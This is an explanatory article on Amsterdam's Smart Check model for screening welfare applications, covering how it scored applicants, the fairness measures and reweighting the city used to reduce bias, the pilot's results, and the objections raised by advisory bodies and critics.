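# Smart Check: Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair algorithm for screening welfare applications

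## What Smart Check was for and how it scored an application

Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) was a machine-learning model that the city of Amsterdam built to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Work on it began in 2019. The city tested the model for bias and adjusted the training data to reduce the bias it found. In 2023 it piloted the model on incoming applications, and new disparities between groups appeared. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot that November. Much of what the public knows about Smart Check comes from a joint 2025 investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the magazine MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city had disclosed several versions of the model to them.

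### From application to investigation

Welfare here means *bijstand*, the income support of last resort that Dutch municipalities pay under the national Participation Act. About 35,000 people in Amsterdam were receiving it at the end of 2024. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register (a public database of government algorithms), describes how the city handles applications. An application goes first to the Income Support Department, where caseworkers settle many cases using the form and supporting documents. If the information is incomplete or ambiguous, a caseworker can send the file to Work and Income Enforcement (Enforcement), whose staff have wider powers.

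The fullest account of those powers is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republication of MIT Technology Review's story. Officials can request bank records, summon people to city hall and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. An investigation may end in a rejection, a lower benefit or a request to correct the paperwork, and the applicant may wait longer for money. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy advisor for the city and a former fraud investigator, supplied figures showing that more than half of the investigations of applications found no evidence of wrongdoing. In those cases, he said, the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

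Errors missed at this stage can push recipients into debt too. The city can also investigate people who already receive benefits, and anyone who received too much has to repay it. In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam (the municipality) noted that Dutch law defines social-security fraud to include every breach of the duty to supply information, and said it wanted to stop treating people who make a small mistake as fraudsters.

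### Why the city wanted a model

Amsterdam had previously used the Fraud Scorecard, a spreadsheet with a script attached that calculated fraud risk from crude indicators such as education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender. More than a hundred Dutch municipalities used it over two decades although nobody outside had ever validated its calculations, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, and officials phased it out nationally in 2020. A much larger failure became public in 2019, the year Amsterdam began designing Smart Check. The national government had been using an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who received childcare benefits, and over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Rotterdam ranked all its welfare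 recipients from 2017 to 2021 with a model of 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and referred the top tenth for investigation. When Lighthouse Reports analysed the model, it found higher scores for parents, women, young people and people who spoke poor Dutch. Rotterdam suspended its model only in 2021 and the findings came out in 2023, so this case was more a warning during Smart Check's development than a reason for starting it.

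Until 2007, the department's policy had been to visit every applicant at home. Bodaar himself wanted checks only on the people who really needed checking. The city's internal documents described this goal as fewer investigations, with a higher share ending in rejection. The documents also listed the aims of avoiding bias against vulnerable groups and outperforming human caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) stressed that the city wanted to keep people from running up debts by receiving money they would later owe back, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. In one document, the city projected that the model would spare up to 125 Amsterdammers debt collection and save €2.4 million annually.

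A model that sorts applications better than caseworkers do can serve two of these aims at once, fewer investigations and better-founded ones, because it drops the weakest referrals first. But better sorting does not necessarily reduce bias. A model can be more accurate overall and still make most of its mistakes about one group, so the city had to measure bias separately.

### The fifteen features

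Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, or features, about each applicant. Some came from the national population register, which holds a person's address and housing situation. Others came from the city's own income files, which cover earlier benefits, assets and income. The features MIT Technology Review named include whether someone had applied for or received benefits before, the sum of their assets, and the number of addresses they had on file.

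The designers left out gender, nationality and age. They excluded age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and advocates. They also tried to avoid proxies, which are features that look neutral but vary with a sensitive characteristic, so that a model can treat two groups differently without receiving data on who belongs to which. Postal codes are the usual example, since some neighbourhoods have a high share of residents from one ethnic group, and the city excluded them. In Rotterdam, the clearest proxy was language. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high-risk because of their language amounts to indirect discrimination by origin.

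The designers knew that leaving out the obvious proxies would not remove the problem. Almost any fact about a person's housing or money will correlate with something sensitive. For example, someone who arrived in the Netherlands two years ago may well have a different number of addresses on file from someone born in Amsterdam, and if so, the model's use of that number will affect the two unequally. Only testing can show how strong the correlation is and how much it changes the score.

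### How the model turned features into a score

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that Microsoft released in an open-source package (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, *InterpretML*, 2019). The city chose this type of model over more opaque alternatives, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

The idea is fairly simple. For every feature, the training procedure learns one curve. Feed in an applicant's value for that feature and the curve returns a number, positive if the value makes an investigation-worthy application more likely and negative if it makes one less likely. ("Investigation-worthy" was the label that Smart Check predicted. It means that an application warrants a closer look, which is broader than fraud.) The model then adds up the numbers:

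$$s = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{15}(x_{15})$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_{15}$ are the applicant's values, $f_1$ to $f_{15}$ are the learned curves, and $\beta_0$ is a constant that is the same for everybody. The sum $s$ can be any number, so a last step squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no label the standard way to do this is the logistic function:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

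A sum of zero gives a score of 0.5. Amsterdam's threshold was 0.56, which an application passes when its sum is above roughly 0.24.

The "boosting" in the name refers to how the curves are built. The procedure makes a very small correction to the curve for one feature, moves on to the next feature, and cycles through all of them repeatedly, each time reducing the remaining error. Rotterdam's model also used boosting, but it combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions that could concern different features. The effect of any single feature then depends on the answers to other questions, so nobody can read it directly from the model. Restricting each step to one feature avoids this. Nori and colleagues also allow extra terms for pairs of features that matter in combination; if Amsterdam's version had any, they were added to the same sum.

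In tests by Nori and colleagues, the restriction mostly did not reduce accuracy by much. One of their datasets, on predicting people's income, had 14 features, about as many as Smart Check. They measured the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The explainable boosting machine reached 0.928, level with the best of the four other methods.

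To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the constant is zero and only four features contribute to the scores of two applicants, who differ only in income.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier benefits | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Assets | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Number of addresses | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Income | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Score | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Result at a threshold of 0.56 | flagged | not flagged |

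An employee looking at these columns can see that income made the difference, which is an advantage over Rotterdam's system. But the employee can't tell from them why a certain income should add 0.1 to an applicant's sum. The model learned that curve from the records the city used for training, and if those records are skewed, the model will be skewed too, even though employees can see how each factor affects the sum.

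### What the model learned from

The training data consisted of about 3,400 past investigations by city employees. The outcome of each investigation determined whether the application was labelled investigation-worthy. The training procedure then searched for patterns in the features that distinguished investigation-worthy applications from the rest.

More than half of the training records were labelled investigation-worthy, which seems to conflict with Bodaar's figure that more than half of investigations found no wrongdoing. The label may explain the difference, since an application can deserve a closer look and still involve no wrongdoing, or the two figures may cover different sets of investigations.

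The bigger mismatch is with the population at large. Lighthouse Reports pointed out that caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people. A model trained on files in which half the cases warrant investigation will tend to produce scores that are too high for a population where few do. If 7% of all applications really warranted investigation, the training data were split evenly, and both kinds of application otherwise looked the same in the files as in the world, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9%. Those assumptions are too simple to be realistic, but they show that a score above one half did not have to mean "more likely than not". The threshold did turn out to matter in the live pilot.

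The labels could also be biased, because they recorded employees' judgments. Sennay Ghebreab, scientific director of the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, which the city consulted, warned that historical data would bring historic biases with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the files contain 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and that 50 applications in each group truly warranted investigation. If employees judged the non-Dutch group more harshly and wrongly marked ten of its sound applications as needing investigation, the files would show 50 cases among Dutch applicants and 60 among non-Dutch applicants. The model has no feature for nationality, but it will pick up part of that gap through any feature that differs between the groups. A test on other records from the same archive would not expose the error, because the test labels contain it too, and predictions that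 repeat it would count as correct.

Another concern is that the archive covers only people whom someone had already decided to investigate, so it contains no evidence of what investigating everyone else would have found. If caseworkers tended to overlook a certain kind of faulty application, the model had few examples of it to learn from.

The city admitted that its labelling was prone to subjective interpretation. This seems hard to avoid with a label like "investigation-worthy". Deciding whether a file deserves a closer look takes judgement, unlike checking whether someone's bank balance exceeds a limit, and two experienced employees could disagree without either being careless.

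### Four possible outcomes

Any prediction of this kind can be right or wrong in two ways.

| | Application warranted investigation | Application did not warrant it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positive | False positive (wrongly flagged) |
| Not flagged | False negative | True negative |

A false positive puts someone through an unnecessary investigation. A false negative lets through an application that needed attention, and the applicant may later face a demand for repayment. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. At 0.65, applicant A in the example above would not have been flagged, but some applicants whose files contained serious errors would also have been missed. Every fairness measure the city considered is a ratio of the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, calculated separately for each group.

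The counts depend on human judgement, since an employee has to decide whether a flagged application warranted investigation. False negatives are especially hard to count. Enforcement does not normally look at unflagged applications, so a missed case is found only if somebody goes back and checks.

### What happened after a flag

The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that Smart Check only gave advice, and it listed three steps that employees took after a flag. First, an Enforcement employee checked whether the application was worth investigating, and if it was not, sent it back to Income Support for ordinary processing. If it was, a second Enforcement employee fully investigated it and wrote an opinion. An Income Support employee then made the decision, and a colleague reviewed it. Applications without a flag went straight to Income Support, where staff could still refer them to Enforcement.

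The city also wrote work instructions and trained employees to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. This mattered because most of the protection against a wrong flag came from the first employee, who saw the file only after the model had marked it as suspect. The later steps could prevent a wrong refusal, but by then the applicant might already have had to hand over bank statements or had investigators come to their home.

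## How the city measured bias and reweighted the data

To test Smart Check for bias, the city checked whether it performed equally well for different groups, such as men and women or Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Equal performance can be defined in several ways, and a model that meets one definition can fail another.

### Four measures of the same model

Let $TP$, $FP$, $TN$ and $FN$ be the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in a group, and $N$ the number of people in it. The methodology article Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* defines four measures and gives these results for the first version of Smart Check:

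| Measure | What it compares between groups | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | $\frac{TP+FP}{N}$ | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flags that are wrong | $\frac{FP}{TP+FP}$ | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | $\frac{FP}{N}$ | 13.70% | 17.68% |
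| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people as a share of those whose applications did not warrant investigation | $\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$ | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on three of the measures, and Dutch applicants do worse on the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong. Out of 1,000 applicants from each group, the model flags 346 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and 530 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly. Wrongly flagged people are therefore a larger share of all non-Dutch applicants (17.7% versus 13.7%) but a smaller share of those flagged (33% versus 40%). The false positive rate is the share of people with sound applications (ones that did not warrant investigation) who are flagged. About 530 of the Dutch applicants and 403 of the non-Dutch applicants have sound applications, so a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application is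 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as a Dutch one.

So a flagged Dutch applicant could rightly complain that flags were less reliable for Dutch people, and a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application could rightly complain that the model was much more likely to flag them.

Much of the disagreement comes from a difference in base rates, meaning the share of each group's applications that were labeled investigation-worthy. The published figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants.

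### Why the city chose the false positive share

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share across groups because investigating someone without good cause harms them, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It argued that the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions. An extreme case supports this. Suppose a model flags 10 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 500 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and half the flags in each group are wrong. The false discovery rates are equal, but the model wrongly flags 5 Dutch applicants per 1,000 and 250 non-Dutch applicants per 1,000.

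The false positive share also appears, under another name, in the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a general guide for people who build models for the city. The handbook contains a decision tree for choosing a measure, taken from an auditing toolkit called Aequitas. The tree leads to the number of false positives adjusted for group size if the worry is about errors, an intervention can hurt people, and the concern is for everyone in a group whatever their actual outcome. The handbook also describes this measure as practical because it requires only the number of false positives and the size of the group. That would have suited Smart Check, since Enforcement did not normally look at unflagged applications.

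However, when a user chooses to compare errors, the tree leads to error measures only if the labels are trustworthy, because the labels define what counts as an error. The city had admitted that Smart Check's labels were open to subjective interpretation. If the labels aren't trustworthy, the tree leads instead to counterfactual fairness, which uses assumptions about cause and effect to work out how a decision would change if a person's characteristics were different.

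Another weakness of the false positive share is that two groups with the same share can have different false positive rates if their base rates differ. If the city had brought the non-Dutch share down to the Dutch figure of 13.70%, a sound non-Dutch application would still have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a sound Dutch one. This is because only about 40% of the non-Dutch applications in these data were sound, against 53% of the Dutch ones, so the wrong flags would have been spread over a smaller part of the group. The gap is smaller when few applications in either group warrant investigation. With base rates of 5% and 10%, the same share would give false positive rates of 14.4% and 15.2%.

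### The pre-pilot test

In May 2022 the city's analytics team ran the first model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications to determine which flags were correct. Their findings had no consequences for the applicants.

The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to the Pulitzer Center.

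"Western" is a statistical category here. For a different Amsterdam model, openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning* followed Statistics Netherlands and classed Turkey, Africa, Latin America and Asia (except Indonesia and Japan) as non-Western. If the Smart Check team used the same definition, Japanese applicants counted as Western and Turkish applicants as non-Western. A test by nationality can also miss bias against the children of migrants, because someone born in Amsterdam to Moroccan parents who holds only a Dutch passport counts as Dutch. Many victims of the childcare benefits scandal were the children of migrants.

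It is unclear which applications these gaps describe. The 30% figure matches the ratio between the false positive shares in the table above (17.68 to 13.70), which suggests that both come from the same data. But base rates of 47% and 60% look more like the archive of past investigations, where more than half the records were investigation-worthy, than a cross-section of applicants, of whom caseworkers flagged about 7%. The comparison used either archive records or an unusual set of applications, so the gap among ordinary applicants could have been different.

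The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction from the first model, as they were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than non-Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports found that the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the caseworker process.

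This makes it harder to argue that the model simply copied the caseworkers' prejudices. But its training labels came from the outcomes of investigations, not from caseworkers' decisions to refer someone, so it could still have inherited bias from investigators who were too harsh on non-Dutch applicants.

### How reweighting works

The team knew that the project would end if they could not correct the bias. They turned to reweighting, which makes some training records count more and others less, and applied it only to nationality. They gave more weight to Western records labeled investigation-worthy and non-Western records without that label, and less weight to the other two combinations of nationality and label.

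These directions match a standard method by the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders, which the City of Amsterdam's handbook lists as an option. Whether the Smart Check team used exactly that method is unconfirmed. In the standard version, the weight for group $g$ and label $l$ is the expected number of records divided by the observed number:

$$w(g,l) = \frac{N_g \times N_l \,/\, N}{N_{g,l}}$$

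$N_g$ is the number of records from the group, $N_l$ the number with the label, $N_{g,l}$ the number with both, and $N$ the total. The top of the fraction is the number of records that would have both if group and label were unrelated.

Take an invented archive of 1,000 records, 300 of them non-Western and 700 Western, with 500 investigation-worthy records overall.

| Combination | Observed | Expected | Weight | Weighted total |
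|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 150 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 150 |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 300 | 350 | 1.17 | 350 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 400 | 350 | 0.875 | 350 |

Before reweighting, 67% of the non-Western records and 43% of the Western ones are labeled investigation-worthy. Afterwards, the figure is 50% for both groups, and nationality no longer predicts the label.

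During training, an error on a record with a weight of 1.5 counts twice as much as an error on a record with a weight of 0.75, so the procedure learns different curves than it would from unweighted data. Suppose that having many addresses on file had raised people's scores mainly because non-Western applicants tended to have more addresses. Once reweighting removes the link between nationality and label, that part of the curve flattens. A feature that separates investigation-worthy applications from sound ones within both groups keeps most of its effect. Only the training procedure used applicants' nationality, and the finished model still receives no information about it.

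The method balances labels rather than errors, so it can't guarantee equal false positive shares, and the team had to test the new model for them. It also doesn't distinguish employees' correct labels from their mistakes. In the example, every non-Western record labelled investigation-worthy gets a weight of 0.75.

### What improved and what got worse

After reweighting, the false positive share, which was the city's chosen measure of bias, was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also closed. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

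The city also believed that the model was better than its staff at picking out applications to investigate. The Pulitzer Center reported that internal testing showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether "accuracy" meant the share of flags that were right or the share of all applications that the model sorted correctly. The pre-pilot test was much better suited to measuring the share of flags that were right, because the experts reinvestigated flagged applications, while unflagged ones were compared with caseworkers' earlier judgments.

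The bias against men remained because the team had not tried to correct it. The first model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and reweighting widened the difference. A city spokesperson later said that the bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children, so the claim about "almost all sensitive characteristics" covered only those the city had tested. Lighthouse Reports suspected that the correction for nationality had harmed parents. This is plausible, because a model that relies less on some features will rely more on others, some of which could be more common among parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised a related worry about people who belong to more than one group, such as migrant women.

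The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially. Flags on non-Dutch applicants had already been more reliable than flags on Dutch applicants, and they became more reliable still. This was probably because reweighting lowered the scores of many non-Dutch applicants and raised those of many Dutch ones, so only the stronger non-Dutch cases stayed above the threshold while weaker Dutch cases moved above it.

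### Were the trade-offs inevitable?

Lighthouse Reports overstated the mathematics when it described this kind of trade-off as "mathematically guaranteed". It argued that if base rates differ, reducing bias on the false positive rate will invariably increase bias on the false discovery rate, statistical parity, or both.

Let $p$ be a group's base rate, and let the false negative rate ($FNR$) be the share of investigation-worthy applications that the model misses. The model then correctly flags a fraction $p(1-FNR)$ of the group. For each correct flag there are $FDR/(1-FDR)$ wrong ones, where $FDR$ is the false discovery rate. Dividing the wrong flags by the fraction of sound applications, $1-p$, gives the false positive rate ($FPR$):

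$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{FDR}{1-FDR} \times (1-FNR)$$

A group's false positive rate depends on its base rate as well as its false discovery rate and false negative rate. When base rates differ, a model that makes some correct flags and some wrong ones therefore cannot equalise all three error rates across groups. For example, if two groups have base rates of 47% and 60%, and both have a false discovery rate of 35% and a false negative rate of 50%, their false positive rates are 24% and 40%.

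It does not apply to the measure that Amsterdam chose. The false positive share is the share of people flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, a formula that does not include the base rate. For example, a model could correctly flag 30% of each group and wrongly flag another 14%, even if the groups' base rates were 47% and 60%. Statistical parity would hold, with 44% of each group flagged, and both groups would have a false positive share of 14% and a false discovery rate of 32%.

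The false positive rates in this example are still unequal, at 26% and 35%, but the gap is about half the first model's. Going from the first model to the imaginary one would therefore reduce the gap on all four measures, which contradicts the claim that improving one must worsen another.

It may not have been possible to build such a model from Smart Check's 15 features. The model would have had to find 30 investigation-worthy applications among every 100 Dutch applicants, up from the first model's 21, with almost no extra wrong flags. Reweighting was unlikely to achieve this because it adds no new information about applicants. The trade-offs that Lighthouse Reports found were real and may have been unavoidable in practice with these data, though better data could in principle have eased them.

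Some of the confusion comes from Lighthouse Reports' wording. It explains that the city chose the false positive *share*, but then writes that the city compared false positive *rates* with those of caseworkers, and later treats the reweighting as progress on the false positive rate. The impossibility concerns the rate, not the share that the city was trying to equalise.

### What the measures can show about discrimination in law

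A model could have equal results on the city's measure and still break discrimination law. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), Hilde Weerts's report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, compares fairness measures in general with the legal test. Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology whose earlier work is cited in the city's handbook, also interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector.

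Dutch law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Using a protected trait such as nationality as a criterion is direct discrimination, with a few exceptions, and leaving such traits out of a model is generally enough to avoid it. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule particularly disadvantages a protected group compared with others in a similar situation, without an objective justification. To justify the rule, an organisation needs a legitimate aim and a suitable, necessary and proportionate means of achieving it. Fairness measures can help compare groups, but they cannot determine who is in a similar situation or what is proportionate, and Dutch law has no fixed percentage above which a gap becomes discrimination.

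Amsterdam tried to equalise wrong flags across groups, but the law goes further. According to Weerts, selecting someone for a check on the basis of a risk profile is a disadvantage in itself, even if no sanction follows. The first model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones, and on Weerts's account the city would have to justify that difference even if every flag were correct. The supposed gain in accuracy therefore also mattered legally, because a selection method that disadvantages a protected group cannot be justified if it does not work.

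Weerts also warned that if an organisation knows the outcome only for people it has already investigated, it cannot reliably estimate the false positive or false negative rate without further assumptions. The usual remedy is to investigate a random sample. Amsterdam's archive had the same gap in its outcomes, so the 25.86% and 43.88% in the table above are best read as describing the investigated files, not applicants in general. The false positive share is more reliable, provided that someone investigates every flagged application in a representative set.

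Weerts was sceptical of technical corrections that aim for equal numbers without establishing why the numbers differ. A model may be less accurate for one group, the labels may be biased, or the groups may really differ because of inequality in society, and each cause calls for a different response. A correction can also close a gap by making things worse for the group that was better off. Reweighting could have done this in Amsterdam, since it gave more weight to records of Western applicants labelled worth investigating, and equal shares could mean either that wrong flags fell for one group or that they rose for the other. None of the 14 professionals said they used such methods, and several were reluctant to, so Amsterdam's approach seems to have been unusual.

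The legality of using a protected trait to correct a model is also unsettled. Dutch law allows preferential treatment of women and of ethnic or cultural minorities under strict conditions, to reduce an actual disadvantage. Weerts considered it fairly clear that improving bad data serves to prevent discrimination. Where a model reflects real inequality, the line between preventing discrimination and giving preferential treatment is much harder to draw. Amsterdam's reweighting could fall on either side, depending on why investigators had labelled more of the non-Dutch files investigation-worthy. The weights compensated for faulty labels if investigators had been too harsh, but if the difference was real, they lowered the scores of non-Western applicants despite it. Nobody can tell which from the archive because, as Weerts pointed out, the validity of labels can't be judged from the dataset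 alone.

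## Who reviewed the project and what the critics argued

By the spring of 2023, the reweighted model had done well in the city's own tests. Several other parties had reviewed Smart Check by then, and most approved of it. The Participation Council, which represented the people the model would score, had asked the city to stop a year earlier.

### The official reviews

The city consulted the consulting firm Deloitte, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and its own data protection officer. All three approved the project, according to the Pulitzer Center, but none of them decided whether it went ahead. Under European privacy law, a data protection officer advises and monitors compliance, and the organisation makes the decision. The commission is independent but also only advises, and Deloitte was working for the city under contract.

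Staff also worked through a stack of assessments, which the city listed in the Algorithm Register:

- a Data Protection Impact Assessment, which European law requires for high-risk uses of personal data
- the Human Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, which the Dutch interior ministry published in 2021
- an Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment
- a quick scan of information security
- the Ethical Guide, the city's own tool for judging the side effects of digital projects.

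The register entry linked only to the first of these, so residents could not read there how the city had weighed human rights. In assessments like these, a team must write down the risks and what it will do about them, but it can still go ahead if serious risks remain. Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023), a briefing on Dutch algorithm policy, criticised the government for not making the human rights assessment or the register binding.

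Entries in the register don't need anyone's approval. The city submitted Smart Check in the spring of 2023, shortly before the live pilot. In its entry, the city claimed, based on its own tests, that Smart Check treated applicants more equally and selected applications better than staff did.

The elected city council heard about the project in March 2023, about four years after work began and in the same month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member for the Green Party, thought that a project combining algorithms and fraud prevention deserved a debate. In her view, officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. She later said that questions such as what kind of profiling is justified are political or ethical and cannot be settled with a checkbox.

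The Amsterdam Court of Audit, which scrutinises city policy, examined the city's handling of algorithms that same year. It assessed the general framework for managing them and how that framework had worked for three algorithms. *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), the reply from the city executive (the mayor and aldermen), does not name the three, so it is unconfirmed whether Smart Check was among them. The auditors found that the framework adequately covered 49 of 61 relevant risks. They advised the executive to decide for itself whether an algorithm was fair, and to discuss with the council how certain the city should be that an algorithm is free of bias. In October 2023, after the pilot had ended, the executive agreed and promised to change the framework so that high-risk algorithms would need its approval. This suggests that such approval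 was not a standard requirement when Smart Check went live.

### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council could advise the city whether or not the city asked, but it had no veto. In late 2021, city employees presented Smart Check to the Council and explained the model's purpose, the data it used, their bias analysis and how staff's work would change. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found the group Women on Welfare in the 1970s, recalled that everyone was against it. Two more meetings did not change their minds. In March 2022, the Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued", and stopped engaging with the project.

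openresearch.amsterdam lists three grounds for this advice. The Council objected to variables such as year of birth, because it considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor for fraud. It found it disproportionate to process personal data in this way to detect a small percentage of irregularities. And it was worried that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

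Changing the model could answer only the first objection. The team reduced the number of variables, removed age, and took more care to demonstrate that it used personal data responsibly, but every application would still go through the model. Another year passed before the city council heard about it. openresearch.amsterdam nevertheless concludes that citizen participation played a crucial role in the development. That is fair for the list of features, but the Council's advice had no visible effect on the decision whether to build the model at all.

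The letter also came two months before the pre-pilot test showed that the first model was biased, and the Council had already withdrawn by the time the city had to decide what to do about the bias.

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the live pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have agreed. He said there was too much emotion in the group about the whole benefits system, and that its members were very scared of another scandal. He may be right, though he joined the team only after the reweighting, months after the letter. Even if he is, the members could still have had good reasons to object. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association, which assists people on benefits, feared that officials could hide behind "digital walls" and that applicants would find mistakes harder to correct.

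### The 3% argument

In its letter the Council also wrote that only around 3% of welfare applications were fraudulent, which made the algorithm disproportionate. There is a sound statistical point behind this. When a model looks for something rare, even a small error rate among the many sound applications produces more wrong flags than right ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model finds 60% of the applications it should find and wrongly flags 10% of the others. For every 1,000 applications, the results depend on how common the target is:

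| Applications the model should find | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 18 | 97 | 84% |
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 60% |
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 40% |

But Smart Check looked for any significant error, not only fraud, so the true figure could be well above 3%. It also isn't clear what the Council's figure counted, because Dutch law defines fraud so broadly.

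This reply works better for the last column than for the one before it, because a broader target makes a flag more reliable but only reduces the number of people wrongly flagged from 97 to 80. Someone with a sound application has a 10% chance of an unnecessary investigation in every row.

Nobody knows which row comes closest to Amsterdam. Caseworkers flagged around 7% of people, and more than half of investigations found no wrongdoing. If the two figures describe the same process, investigators found wrongdoing by fewer than 3.5% of people, which is close to the Council's number. But that leaves out faulty applications that caseworkers missed and those that deserved a closer look but turned out to be fine.

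On proportionality, the city argued that staff already screened every application, so a model that selected cases better than they did would mean fewer needless investigations, however rare fraud was. That is a good answer if the model does select better, but it doesn't fully meet the Council's objection about personal data, because the city would still calculate a risk score for every applicant to find a few.

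### Hans de Zwart's objections

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, had been reviewing the city's AI systems for nearly two years when he saw the plan for Smart Check in February 2023. He thought its problems were fundamental and impossible to fix. He criticised the plan in a letter to officials, and in early November, after the pilot, he formally recommended that the city stop using the model.

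One of his arguments was that a model can be fair to each group separately and unfair to people who belong to two of them. Imagine four groups of equal size, with these shares of people wrongly flagged:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Non-Dutch | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Average | 15% | 15% | 15% |

A model can show no difference when tested by sex or nationality alone, yet wrongly flag Dutch women twice as often as Dutch men, and non-Dutch men twice as often as non-Dutch women. If these rates were reversed, migrant women, the group de Zwart gave as an example, would be wrongly flagged twice as often as migrant men. The city's reweighting could not target such a pattern because it did not take sex into account.

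Testing the four combinations would have exposed the problem in this example, and the city had enough records to do so. De Zwart's point was that the model might then still be unfair to a smaller group, such as migrant women in certain postal codes, and so on. The limited number of records supports his argument. The results that the city later shared with Lighthouse Reports covered sex, three age limits, Dutch and Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood, each on its own. Combining them gives up to 72 groups (two sexes, four age bands, three nationality categories and three kinds of parental status). If the 3,400 past investigations were spread evenly, each group would have about 47 people. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of such a group, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, too wide to tell a 10% rate from a 20% rate. With only four groups of 850,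 it would be about two and a half points. So the city could have checked the larger combinations, but no test on these records could have ruled out bias in the smaller ones.

De Zwart also argued that the city had not shown enough need for the model, or enough benefit from it, to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Before the pilot, the evidence of benefit was the city's own tests and projections. Need is harder to show than benefit because it depends on whether something less intrusive would work, such as helping people fill in the form correctly. De Zwart wondered why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

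His most general objection was to using data on past behaviour to judge what citizens will do, which he considered fundamentally unpredictable. This objection only partly applies to Smart Check, because the model assessed applications that had already been submitted, and an investigator could try to establish whether they contained errors. But the score still depended on other people's files, so someone with a faultless application could get a high score because earlier applicants with similar assets and addresses had made mistakes. A caseworker who notices a missing bank statement is at least reacting to something in the applicant's own file.

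### The case for going on

Caseworkers also have hunches about people, and the city had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that many of de Zwart's concerns about layered biases apply equally to the caseworker process. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than humans when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

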